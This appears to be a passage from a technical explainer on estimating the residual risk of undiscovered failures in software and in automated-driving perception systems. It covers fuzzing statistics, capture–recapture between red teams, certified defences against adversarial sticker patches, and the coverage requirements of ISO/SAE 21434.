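A clean record shows only that each test passed. Böhme proposed using more of what testers observe, by treating testing like a wildlife survey. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how much they have missed from the species they caught only once or twice. In testing, each test corresponds to an insect, and its species is the kind of behaviour it produced, such as the route it took through a program's code.

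The best-known estimate comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows something new, is

discovery probability ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests. Suppose a team has run 10,000 simulated approaches with randomly chosen stickers and sorted the failures by cause. Twelve kinds of failure appeared once each, and the others appeared more often. The chance that the next approach shows a new kind of failure is then about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the team can expect to wait about 830 approaches for one.

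To see why this works, imagine taking any one test out of the series and asking whether it showed something that no other test did. The answer is yes for exactly f₁ of the n tests. In symbols, if kind i has probability pᵢ, it appears exactly once with probability n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average of f₁/n:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

That is also the chance that a test shows a kind that did not appear in n − 1 other tests. Unlike the coupon collector's method for unseen scenario types, this calculation doesn't require a guess about how common an unseen kind might be.

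*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, checks the estimate on a simplified version of the codebreakers' problem. Its program simulates 2,000 messages, each with a three-letter key from a book in which some keys are more popular than others. The messages used 1,009 different keys, 802 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next message has a new key is 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In 1,000 further messages, the measured share with new keys was 41.2%.

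A figure like 0.12% is less certain because it rests on a count of 12. That count would typically vary by three or four if the team repeated its tests, so the true value could easily be 0.08% or 0.16%. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds, which is a matter of judgement, as it is when researchers group errors into clusters. If the 10,000 tests contained 60 failures and an engineer treated each as its own kind, the estimate would be 0.6%.

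The ecological statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of kinds still missing as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, at least 12 more probably exist. Böhme says it is sensible to treat such an estimate only as a lower bound, since many extremely rare kinds could be absent from the sample.

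### What the estimate adds to a clean record

Böhme was mainly interested in programs where testing has found no failure. He worked with fuzzers, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a program to make it crash. In his example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a library that reads image files. It generated 63.6 million inputs and found no crash, but 447 routes through the code had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about eight in ten million.

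He argues that this also bounds the residual risk, which is the chance that the next test reveals a failure not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book gives a short version of the proof, which splits every kind of behaviour into a part that fails and a part that doesn't. If no test has failed, all the failing parts are still undiscovered, so the chance of discovering something new is at least as large as the chance of a failure.

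The proof applies to the true discovery probability, and the estimate can be lower. For example, the earlier braking program has only one path and divides by zero when the car is already standing at the stop line. After 1,000 random tests with other distances, testers have seen that path 1,000 times and no path exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero although the fault is still there. The failing inputs take the same path, which looks thoroughly tested. An adversarial sticker can cause a similarly hidden failure in a perception system if the picture resembles a clean sign in every respect that the testers record.

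The 3/n limit has no such gap, as long as the tests are independent and the testers recognise failures. It is also usually lower. For 63.6 million clean inputs it would be about five in 100 million, less than a hundredth of the Good–Turing figure, though neither strictly applies to this fuzzer, which adjusts its inputs as it goes. Böhme expects information about kinds of behaviour to make estimates of residual risk more accurate than a bare count of passes, but the arithmetic doesn't support this for independent tests that all pass. Discovery probability is more useful when a team has already found failures and wants to know how likely a new kind is, or when it must decide whether more tests would reveal anything new.

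### Counting tests instead of code

A single test can reveal many new things at once, and this distorts the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, separate three quantities that form a chain:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

The coverage rate is the average number of new items, such as blocks of code, that the next test will reach. If one test in 1,000 reaches new code, and each such test reaches 50 new blocks, the discovery probability is 0.1% but the coverage rate is 0.05 blocks per test. Applying the Good–Turing formula to blocks of code estimates the coverage rate, so the result can greatly overestimate the discovery probability.

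Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a short, common route and a long, rare one. After 99 tests, four blocks have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test takes the long route, which raises the number of such blocks to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one block seen only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03. They adapted the method from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who had noticed that characters in Chinese poems tend to appear together.

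They tested it on eight programs from FuzzBench, a public collection of real software for comparing fuzzers. They switched off the fuzzer's steering so that it sampled the same way throughout, and ran 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each program. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they ran as many tests again as the campaign had already run and counted how many reached new code.

The median error was about one-fifth of Good–Turing's, though it ranged from 50 times smaller on one program to only 5% smaller on another. In one run on a font library, 59 tests accounted for all 425 blocks that had appeared only once after 24 hours. When the run continued until the number of tests had doubled, 58 of the added tests reached new code.

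The difference matters to a team deciding when to stop testing. For a database program, the true discovery probability fell to one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours, and the new estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later. The Good–Turing estimate didn't reach it within 24 hours in any of the 20 runs.

In work presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the measured risk of finding a bug in four programs with bugs that random testing can reach. The last two columns of the table give the average error as a multiple of that risk.

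| Program | Measured risk at the start | Good–Turing | Dependency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimp | 3.8 in 100,000 | 1,091 | 53 |
| File | 3.1 in 100,000 | 124 | 39 |
| Harfbuzz | 1.9 in 100,000 | 3,557 | 348 |
| Libxml2 | 6.7 in a million | 1,190 | 108 |

The new estimate is three to 20 times closer to the real risk but still far above it, because most new behaviour is harmless. An overestimate is safe for claims about remaining bugs, but a team that relied on it might test for much longer than necessary.

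### When tests steer themselves

All these formulas assume that testers draw every test in the same way, but most modern fuzzers don't. A greybox fuzzer records which code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and alters them to make more. As this collection improves, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a particular fault. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimates adaptive bias.

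Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the residual risk in greybox fuzzing campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the allowed level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk that low.

Suppose a team tries 9,000 random stickers on a stop sign without a failure, which limits the failure rate of random stickers to about 0.033%. The team then switches to an algorithm that keeps altering the patterns that most reduce the detector's confidence. If the algorithm soon fools the detector on one trial in 50, the earlier limit, which applies only to random stickers, is about 60 times too low for the next trial.

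This finding applies to a different way of testing than Lee and Böhme's. When sampling stays the same, Good–Turing overestimates the discovery probability because one test can reach many new blocks of code. When a fuzzer chooses inputs based on earlier results, its chance of a discovery rises, but the estimate still averages over the earlier, less effective tests, which biases it downward. Both errors can occur in the same campaign, and the larger one determines whether the estimate is too high or too low.

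Lee and Böhme also ran the eight programs with steering switched on and compared estimators designed to correct for it. One, which counts only what has appeared since the fuzzer last added an input to its collection, was typically about 2,600 times too low. Another, which keeps a separate record for each input in the collection and averages the results, was typically about 70 times too high, or 30 times with their dependency-aware correction. Of these, only the estimators that overestimate would be acceptable in a safety argument, and they are very imprecise.

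Researchers disagree about whether the bias goes away by itself. Böhme expected it to fade as a fuzzer runs out of new inputs to collect, but his own example shows that an early plateau can be misleading. Just before the six-hour mark, the number of routes found through the image library seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it then rose sharply and reached 5,392 after a week. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, point out that the bias might also level off or grow again. They plan to compare steered and random campaigns, and to use artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance, but so far they have published only the plan.

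The usual formulas assume random testing, but a steered campaign isn't random. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by shuffling the order of the tests within short stretches of a campaign. Each shuffled stretch behaves like random testing, so the formulas apply to it, and the trend across many stretches predicts the future coverage rate. On four of five programs, the prediction's error was at most a tenth of an uncorrected method's. The prediction covers only what the same fuzzer will find if it continues, and a different search method could find more.

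The formulas also fail for coverage-driven testing, but for a different reason. Böhme notes that they don't apply to tools that design every test to take a new path. Similarly, if a team tests each cell in a grid of driving scenarios once, it will have seen every kind of scenario exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new kind will be 100%, however many cells the team has covered.

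### Two teams and one car

A team can also estimate how many weaknesses remain by comparing its results with another team's. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a new catch.

Suppose two teams independently attack the same car. Team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's weaknesses, so it probably finds about half of all weaknesses, which means that its 15 come from a total of about 30:

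total ≈ (20 × 15)/10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of an estimated 30 different weaknesses, so about five remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of eight would have given an estimated total of 37.5, with about ten unseen, and an overlap of 12 would have given a total of 25, with two unseen.

The calculation assumes that team B can find a weakness on team A's list no more easily than any other. Shared tools violate this assumption. If both teams take their stickers from the same collection of published patterns, neither can find weaknesses that those patterns don't trigger. If half of the car's weaknesses are of this kind, the teams could still find 20 and 15 weaknesses, with ten in common. The estimate of 30 would be right for the weaknesses that the patterns can trigger, but the car would have 60.

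Even teams with separate tools tend to find the same easy weaknesses. Suppose a system has 20 easy weaknesses and 40 hard ones. Team A finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones on average, or 16 + 4 = 20. Team B finds 60% and 7.5%, or 12 + 3 = 15. The expected overlap is 9.6 easy weaknesses and 0.3 hard ones, about ten in total. The teams would again estimate a total of about 30 when the true total is 60, so they would expect about five weaknesses to remain unfound when there are actually 35.

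Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If team A concentrates on stickers and team B on lamps, their lists may share only two weaknesses, and the estimate rises to 150. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same weakness. One report might describe a sticker that works in low sun and the other a glare problem on the left half of the sign. Counting these as one weakness raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

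For a safety claim, underestimating the number of weaknesses is a more serious risk than overestimating it. Teams usually have similar training and read the same papers, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It also covers only the number of weaknesses, and a single remaining one may be easy to exploit.

### Failure rates of neural networks

The same reasoning can give a failure rate for a neural network if testers know its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. They test each kind separately and weight the results. Suppose 90% of approaches to stop signs happen in ordinary daylight, 9% at night and 1% in low sun, and a team runs 3,000 independent tests in each condition. It sees no failures in daylight, three at night and 60 in low sun. The estimated failure rate is

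0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.029%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from daylight, although the team found failures only in other conditions. Even 3,000 daylight tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which would add 0.09 percentage points to the total. To reduce the upper limit on accidents, the team should run most of its further tests in daylight.

Böhme says his framework covers testing that follows an operational profile, provided that the sampling method stays fixed. He also cites earlier work on handling tests that don't match actual use and on revising an estimate after programmers fix a bug. Fixing a neural network often means retraining it, so tests that the old version passed are weak evidence about the new one.

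Very low failure rates call for a different kind of sampling. Suppose that a random pattern of dirt on the sign hides it from the network once in a billion times. Random testing would need about a billion patterns to see one failure. Multilevel splitting instead divides the problem into stages:

1. The testers draw 1,000 random patterns and keep the 100 that lower the network's confidence most.
2. They make 1,000 new patterns by altering these, accepting only changes that keep the confidence at or below the level reached and that respect how common each pattern is.
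3. They repeat this until some of the patterns hide the sign.

If each stage keeps one pattern in ten, nine stages correspond to a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and require about 9,000 patterns plus the extra alterations needed to keep the samples varied. The method works if the confidence falls gradually as the patterns approach a failure, but it can badly underestimate the probability of failures that appear abruptly.

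A related idea is to extrapolate from near misses. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) studies fuzzers that look for differences in a program's behaviour on similar inputs. It uses the statistics of extremes to estimate the risk of differences larger than any seen so far. For the stop sign, a team could record the network's lowest confidence each time the car approaches the sign, then estimate how often confidence would fall far enough for the car to miss it.

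Both techniques estimate how often failures occur under a chosen distribution, such as natural dirt. Multilevel splitting also gives some indication of how much effort an attack would take, because someone trying to fool the network could use the same search. That search can reach a one-in-a-billion failure in a few thousand steps.

### From improbable to hard to find

A network trained on two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million random test points, which puts its error rate on such points below 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence. Yet a gradient search found errors close to almost every point.

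Random tests can bound what an attacker could achieve when testers know how the attacker's changes relate to the random ones, as in the earlier formula for linear models. There, three million random tests without an error would imply that the nearest error is at least about 0.48 away, but doubling that distance would take about 3 × 10²¹ tests. The calculation doesn't apply to the stop sign because a sticker is not a small change to every pixel.

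An estimate also can't cover attacks that the testers had no way of producing. Böhme says his results hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares this with a net that lets small insects through. Similarly, tests with printed stickers that found no failures could not have lowered the estimated risk from near-infrared light, however many were run.

The experiments by Böhme, Lee and their colleagues estimate how much code and how many crashes remain undiscovered in ordinary programs. They don't measure how many physical attacks on perception remain undiscovered, or how well the formulas would work for stickers, lamps and spoofed signals. Physical testing also produces far less data. A fuzzer can try a million inputs in a few minutes, whereas a team with a real car might manage 100 approaches in a day.

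The formulas apply better to attackers if each test is a complete attempt by a team rather than a single sticker. The team has the knowledge, equipment and time set out in the threat model, and can keep adjusting its attack until the time runs out. If 30 such teams try to make the car miss the sign and all fail, the 9.5% limit applies to the next comparable team's chance of success. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 attempts, all unsuccessful.

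A statistical bound is useful only if the test teams have at least as much time and access as the attackers it is meant to cover. A result for teams with two weeks and no access to the car's software doesn't extend to someone with six months and a copy of the model. The teams must also choose their methods separately, because 30 teams with the same toolkit provide little more evidence than one. The count of teams starts again after each update that changes the car's perception system.

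Failed attempts also give a rough measure of the effort an attack takes, which is the sense of "rare" that matters most against an attacker. If 30 teams each spend 80 hours without success, the total is 2,400 hours. If success were equally likely in every hour, the same arithmetic as before would give a rate of at most one success per 800 hours. But a team that has studied the car for 70 hours is probably closer to success than one that has just started, so the chance per hour rises with time. This is adaptive bias again, and a persistent attacker may need fewer than 800 hours.

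Either limit lapses once somebody publishes a pattern that works, because later attackers only have to print it.

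## Can proof replace sampling for part of the attack space?

If 30 teams fail to fool a car's perception system with stickers, the next team may still succeed, because nobody has tried every sticker. Certified robustness is a proof, or a statistical guarantee of stated confidence, that no attack in a defined set changes the output, including attacks nobody has tried. If the proof is sound, even an attacker with full access to the model cannot find an attack in that set that works.

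The set is often a ball around one input. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) defines the ball of radius ε around an image x as every image whose distance from x is at most ε. Suppose x is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, and no value may change by more than 0.01. Each of the 150,528 values then has up to five possible settings, so a single certificate for the ball covers a number of images that is about 105,000 digits long.

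### Calculating the worst case

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim from the network's weights. Many verifiers use bound propagation, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes as a conservative approximation. The verifier starts with the range of each pixel value, works out the lowest and highest output of each neuron in the first layer, and uses those ranges as the inputs to the next layer.

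The three-neuron sign classifier from the discussion of neural coverage illustrates the last step. It reports a stop sign if n₁ − 3n₂ − 2n₃ is positive, and the outputs for the clean sign are 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose each output of the earlier layers can change by at most 0.015. The worst case is 0.885 − 3 × 0.215 − 2 × 0.115 = 0.01, which is still positive, so no change in the set can make the classifier miss the sign. If the outputs can change by 0.02, the worst case is 0.88 − 3 × 0.22 − 2 × 0.12 = −0.02, and the certificate fails. The sticker image in that example had these worst-case outputs.

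A certificate can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose an input v lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs v when v is positive and zero otherwise, and a second neuron outputs −v when v is negative and zero otherwise. The final score is 1.5 minus both outputs. Bounds that treat the neurons as independent let both reach 1, so they allow a score of −0.5 and the certificate fails. But at least one neuron is always at zero, so the true score never falls below 0.5.

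An exact verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases, here positive and negative v, and either proves the claim or finds an attack that disproves it. In the worst case, 50 neurons that can each be on or off give about 10¹⁵ cases, so exact verification can take a lot of computation as networks grow.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a regular contest in which the organisers run all the verifiers on the same hardware and compare their speed and scalability. The previous contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), included a much simplified object detector. The team that proposed it replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels, about one-nineteenth as many pixels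 as a 224 by 224 image.

That detector predicts five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. A verifier succeeds on an image if it proves that at least one of these 845 boxes will still identify the object with enough confidence after any permitted change. The proof rules out a hidden object, but not extra false boxes like those in the SlowTrack attack.

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty so that it can handle large networks. It treats the network as a black box and certifies a new classifier built around it:

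1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image, and record the network's answer.
2. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the probability of that answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal function.

Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem behind this in 2019. In the general form, which *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) restates, the radius is

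R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, the shorter formula is a safe simplification. No change with a straight-line distance below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The shorter formula matches the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a linear model's nearest error. Smoothing turns the estimate into a guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

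Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network recognises the stop sign in 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 98.9%, which gives a radius of 0.57. If the network recognises the sign in all 100,000 copies, the zero-failure calculation from the previous section puts p above 99.993%, and the radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95. Recognising it in all of a million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. A much larger radius requires more noise, which may reduce accuracy on clean images, as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes.

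These radii are tiny compared with the change a sticker makes to an image. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 28. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, certifying that distance would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7, which would hide the sign because pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

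At a 99.9% confidence level, up to about one certificate in 1,000 could still be wrong by chance. The guarantee also depends on properly random noise, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on the random number generator.

### Masking every position of a sticker

A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged, so it calls for a different kind of set. In a 224 by 224 image, a 32 by 32 patch can start at any of 193 rows and 193 columns, which gives 193² = 37,249 positions. A computer can check every position but not every possible content, so the proof has to hold for any content.

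One option is to let all the pixel values in the patch range from 0 to 1 and propagate the bounds through the network. Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence on this technique. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the defence certified 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, but had only 47.8% accuracy on clean images and was computationally infeasible for ImageNet.

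PatchCleanser covers up the patch instead of calculating what it might do. By default, it uses 36 square masks in a six-by-six grid. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide, and the masks start at rows and columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For example, the mask starting at row 33 and column 99 covers a patch starting at row 50 and column 100.

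The defence doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so it works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and ask the network for a label. If all 36 answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all these answers agree with the differing one, return it.
3. If no differing answer passes this test, return the most common answer.

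To certify a clean photograph, the tester checks all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If the network gives the right label for every pair, the defence will return the right label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

The proof rules out a wrong answer at each step. The mask that hides the patch leaves the same pixels as it would on the clean photograph, so the network gives the right label there, and the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong label in step 1. In step 2, if a mask that leaves part of the patch visible produces a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch and the network then gives the right label. The answers disagree, so the defence rejects the wrong label. A wrong majority can't reach step 3, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right label whichever second mask is added, so the defence would already have returned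 that label in step 2.

Knowing all of this doesn't help an attacker, because the proof holds whatever the patch contains. It also covers stickers of any shape that fit inside the square.

### Certified accuracy for single images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, and clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.9%.

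Newer work has tried to certify more images or do so faster. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks that hides every patch position at least six times, and claims 75.5% certified accuracy. It also reports 64.9% for PatchCleanser with a better training method. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests its own method and PatchCURE, a later and more efficient relative of PatchCleanser. The most relevant result for traffic signs comes from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which uses GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign.

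| Defence | Images | Patch, share of pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, better training | ImageNet | 2% | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | GTSRB | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
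| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | GTSRB | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The CertMask figure calls for caution because the four theorems that Lyu and colleagues prove cover where to place the masks, not how to combine the answers. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Suppose six masks hide the sticker and give "stop sign". If the attacker's pattern makes one other masked image give "stop sign" and exactly six others give "speed limit", the rule seems to return "speed limit". Such a pattern may be hard to design, but a certificate has to rule it out.

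Traffic signs were at first much harder to certify than ordinary photographs. Saxena and colleagues found that a small network's error was about 3% with masks near the border of the image, but between 50% and 59% with the four central masks. A central mask hides the digits of a speed limit, so the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. None of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate. The team then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. Half the time, they chose one mask of the pair from the central part of the grid.

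This raised the better network's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Without mask training or any defence, the same network had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, 5.5 percentage points higher than with both. A stop sign may be easier to certify than a speed limit sign, because its eight-sided outline stays visible when a mask covers the middle, but Saxena and colleagues don't give a separate figure for it.

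Masking also takes time. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image for their most accurate setting on ImageNet. A camera that captures 20 frames per second would capture about 13 in that time. A faster setting needed 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images.

### Detection, segmentation and lidar

A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it, so a certificate for the classifier doesn't help if a sticker hides the sign from the detector. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) addresses these hiding attacks by covering the part of the image on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, running an ordinary detector on the rest, and repeating this for many lines. Some of these masks cover the whole sticker, whatever its shape and size, so the detector can still find an object in the uncovered part. But if the sticker is in the middle of a stop sign, any mask that covers it also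 covers about half of the sign.

Some applications can make do with certified detection, which guarantees that the defence either returns the right label or warns that something is wrong. This is easier to prove than a guarantee that the label is always right. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports such certificates for almost every image that the network classified correctly on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, against patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image. However, Xiang and colleagues warn that with vehicles that have no human driver, an attacker who wants to stop traffic may only need to trigger the alarm.

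Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, has received less attention. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) reports early results on ADE20K, a collection of varied everyday scenes. Its defence certified the labels of 46% of pixels on average against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. When the defence only had to detect the attack, it certified 63% of pixels against a 1% patch.

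Smoothing also works for segmentation, but an image with two million pixels needs two million certificates. At 99.9% confidence for each, about 2,000 could be wrong, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that ensuring they are all valid at once takes too many samples. The usual remedy is to certify only pixels whose most frequent label has probability above a threshold τ and to abstain on the rest. According to *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), the certified radius is then σ Φ⁻¹(τ), which is only 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

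For lidar, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) divides a cloud of measured points into overlapping slices, classifies each slice and takes a majority vote. The certificate gives an upper limit on how many votes a change of a given size can alter. The experiments used ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, which contain single objects rather than street scenes. Evidence about the robustness of full lidar detectors comes mostly from attacks. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tested six of these detectors with increasingly strong changes, because a failure against one attack doesn't show whether the detector is weak or the attack is strong.

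### What lies outside the certificate

If a 75-centimetre stop sign exactly fills the classifier's input image, a patch 32 pixels wide out of 224 corresponds to a sticker about 11 centimetres wide. The certificate doesn't cover a larger sticker unless the defender chose larger masks, which leave less of the sign visible. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that voting-based defences can't certify any ImageNet image once the patch reaches 96 pixels.

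A second sticker also lowers certified accuracy substantially. To certify an image against two patches, the network must be right under every combination of four masks. On 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a competing defence could certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels. Long, thin stickers are also harder to certify against, because they don't fit under a square mask of the same area. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

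Projected light and lamps can change the whole picture, so their effects don't fit within a small square patch or a small perturbation ball. Neither does an object that hides the sign. Spoofed lidar or radar signals never pass through the camera's classifier, so its certificate does not cover them. Even a small reflective sticker can fall outside the certified set if its glare spreads to neighbouring pixels. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches.

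Researchers have begun to certify more realistic changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface distorts when the camera's viewpoint changes. *COMMIT* (2024) is about certifying multi-sensor fusion systems against semantic attacks, which change properties such as an object's position or angle instead of individual pixels. A few numbers describe each change, so the set of possible changes is smaller, but the analyst needs an accurate model of how each one alters the sensor data.

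### A share of sampled images

For a certified image, the proof rules out every successful patch of the stated size. But the 60.0% for traffic signs comes from a sample of 2,000 randomly chosen images, so the figure for all similar images is probably between 58% and 62%. That estimate doesn't cover signs unlike those in the dataset, such as snow-covered signs or signs from a country whose designs the network has never seen. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once, so another training run might give a different result.

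Images without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable. Saxena and colleagues also attacked every image with an optimised patch, and the defended network still classified 85.7% correctly. The share it would classify correctly under the best possible attack must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper figure is probably too optimistic, because they optimised the patches against the undefended network and put them at random locations.

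A certificate for a test photograph also doesn't certify the sign in front of a car. Certification needs a clean image and its true label, and Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee individual images in use. A car could use the network's own answer in place of the true label, but Zhou and colleagues prove that if the clean image had a certificate, the same image with a successful sticker can never receive one. This is because the mask that hides the sticker restores the right answer, which differs from the network's answer for the unmasked image.

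Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks to get around this. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the images where the attack fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned and certified the right label for 35.1%, compared with 24.8% for 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified none at either size. MRCert's proof assumes at most one patch per image, and it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE.

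A car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches a junction, and a single certified picture might be enough if the car keeps a sign in memory once it has read it. With 20 pictures and a 60% chance of a certificate for each, the chance of having none would be about one in 100 million if the pictures were independent, but neighbouring pictures aren't. Saxena and colleagues tested single images, so their results don't show how often a whole approach would pass without a certificate.

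### Are the certified sets too far from real attacks?

Critics of certification object that attackers don't limit themselves to the image changes that researchers can certify against. A roadside attacker has no reason to keep changes within 1% per pixel value, and every sticker in the published attacks exceeds that limit. One paper is titled *Is certifying ℓp robustness still worthwhile?*, where ℓp refers to the usual ways of measuring distance between images.

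Only proof has shown that no attack works anywhere in a given part of the attack space. An attack tree, a list of published attacks or a long series of tests without a failure can each miss a pattern that works. Within that part, proof also ends the usual cycle in which someone publishes a defence and someone else breaks it.

The objection is stronger the more easily the attacker can leave the set. He can leave a ball of small pixel changes without effort. To leave the patch set, he has to use a larger sticker, which people may notice, or a second one, which is easy to add. If the threat model really allows only one sticker of up to 11 centimetres, a patch certificate covers that whole branch of the attack tree for the certified images, including patterns nobody has invented yet. The test team could then spend its time on the images without a certificate, and on lamps, projectors and pairs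 of stickers.

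## What coverage do standards and regulators ask for?

A carmaker also has to convince people outside its test team, such as customers and approval authorities, that it has tested enough. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) describes several documents as the de facto references for car security and safety, including ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation 155 and ISO 21448. Some of these documents mention coverage, but none sets a minimum share of attacks that testers must try, so the carmaker has to choose a measure and defend it.

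### The coverage requirement in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles. *ISO/SAE 21434标准要求梳理及翻译*, a blog post, reproduces the standard's provisions in English and Chinese. Under requirement 10-11, a manufacturer that verifies a component by testing must evaluate coverage with "defined test coverage metrics" to determine whether it has tested enough.

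The requirement names no metric or threshold. One manufacturer could report that its tests ran 95% of the statements in its sign-recognition program, and another that its tests tried seven of the ten scenarios in an attack tree, and both would have used a defined metric. The 95% figure is almost no evidence of how the program handles stickers on signs, because a single random image can run all of a neural network's code.

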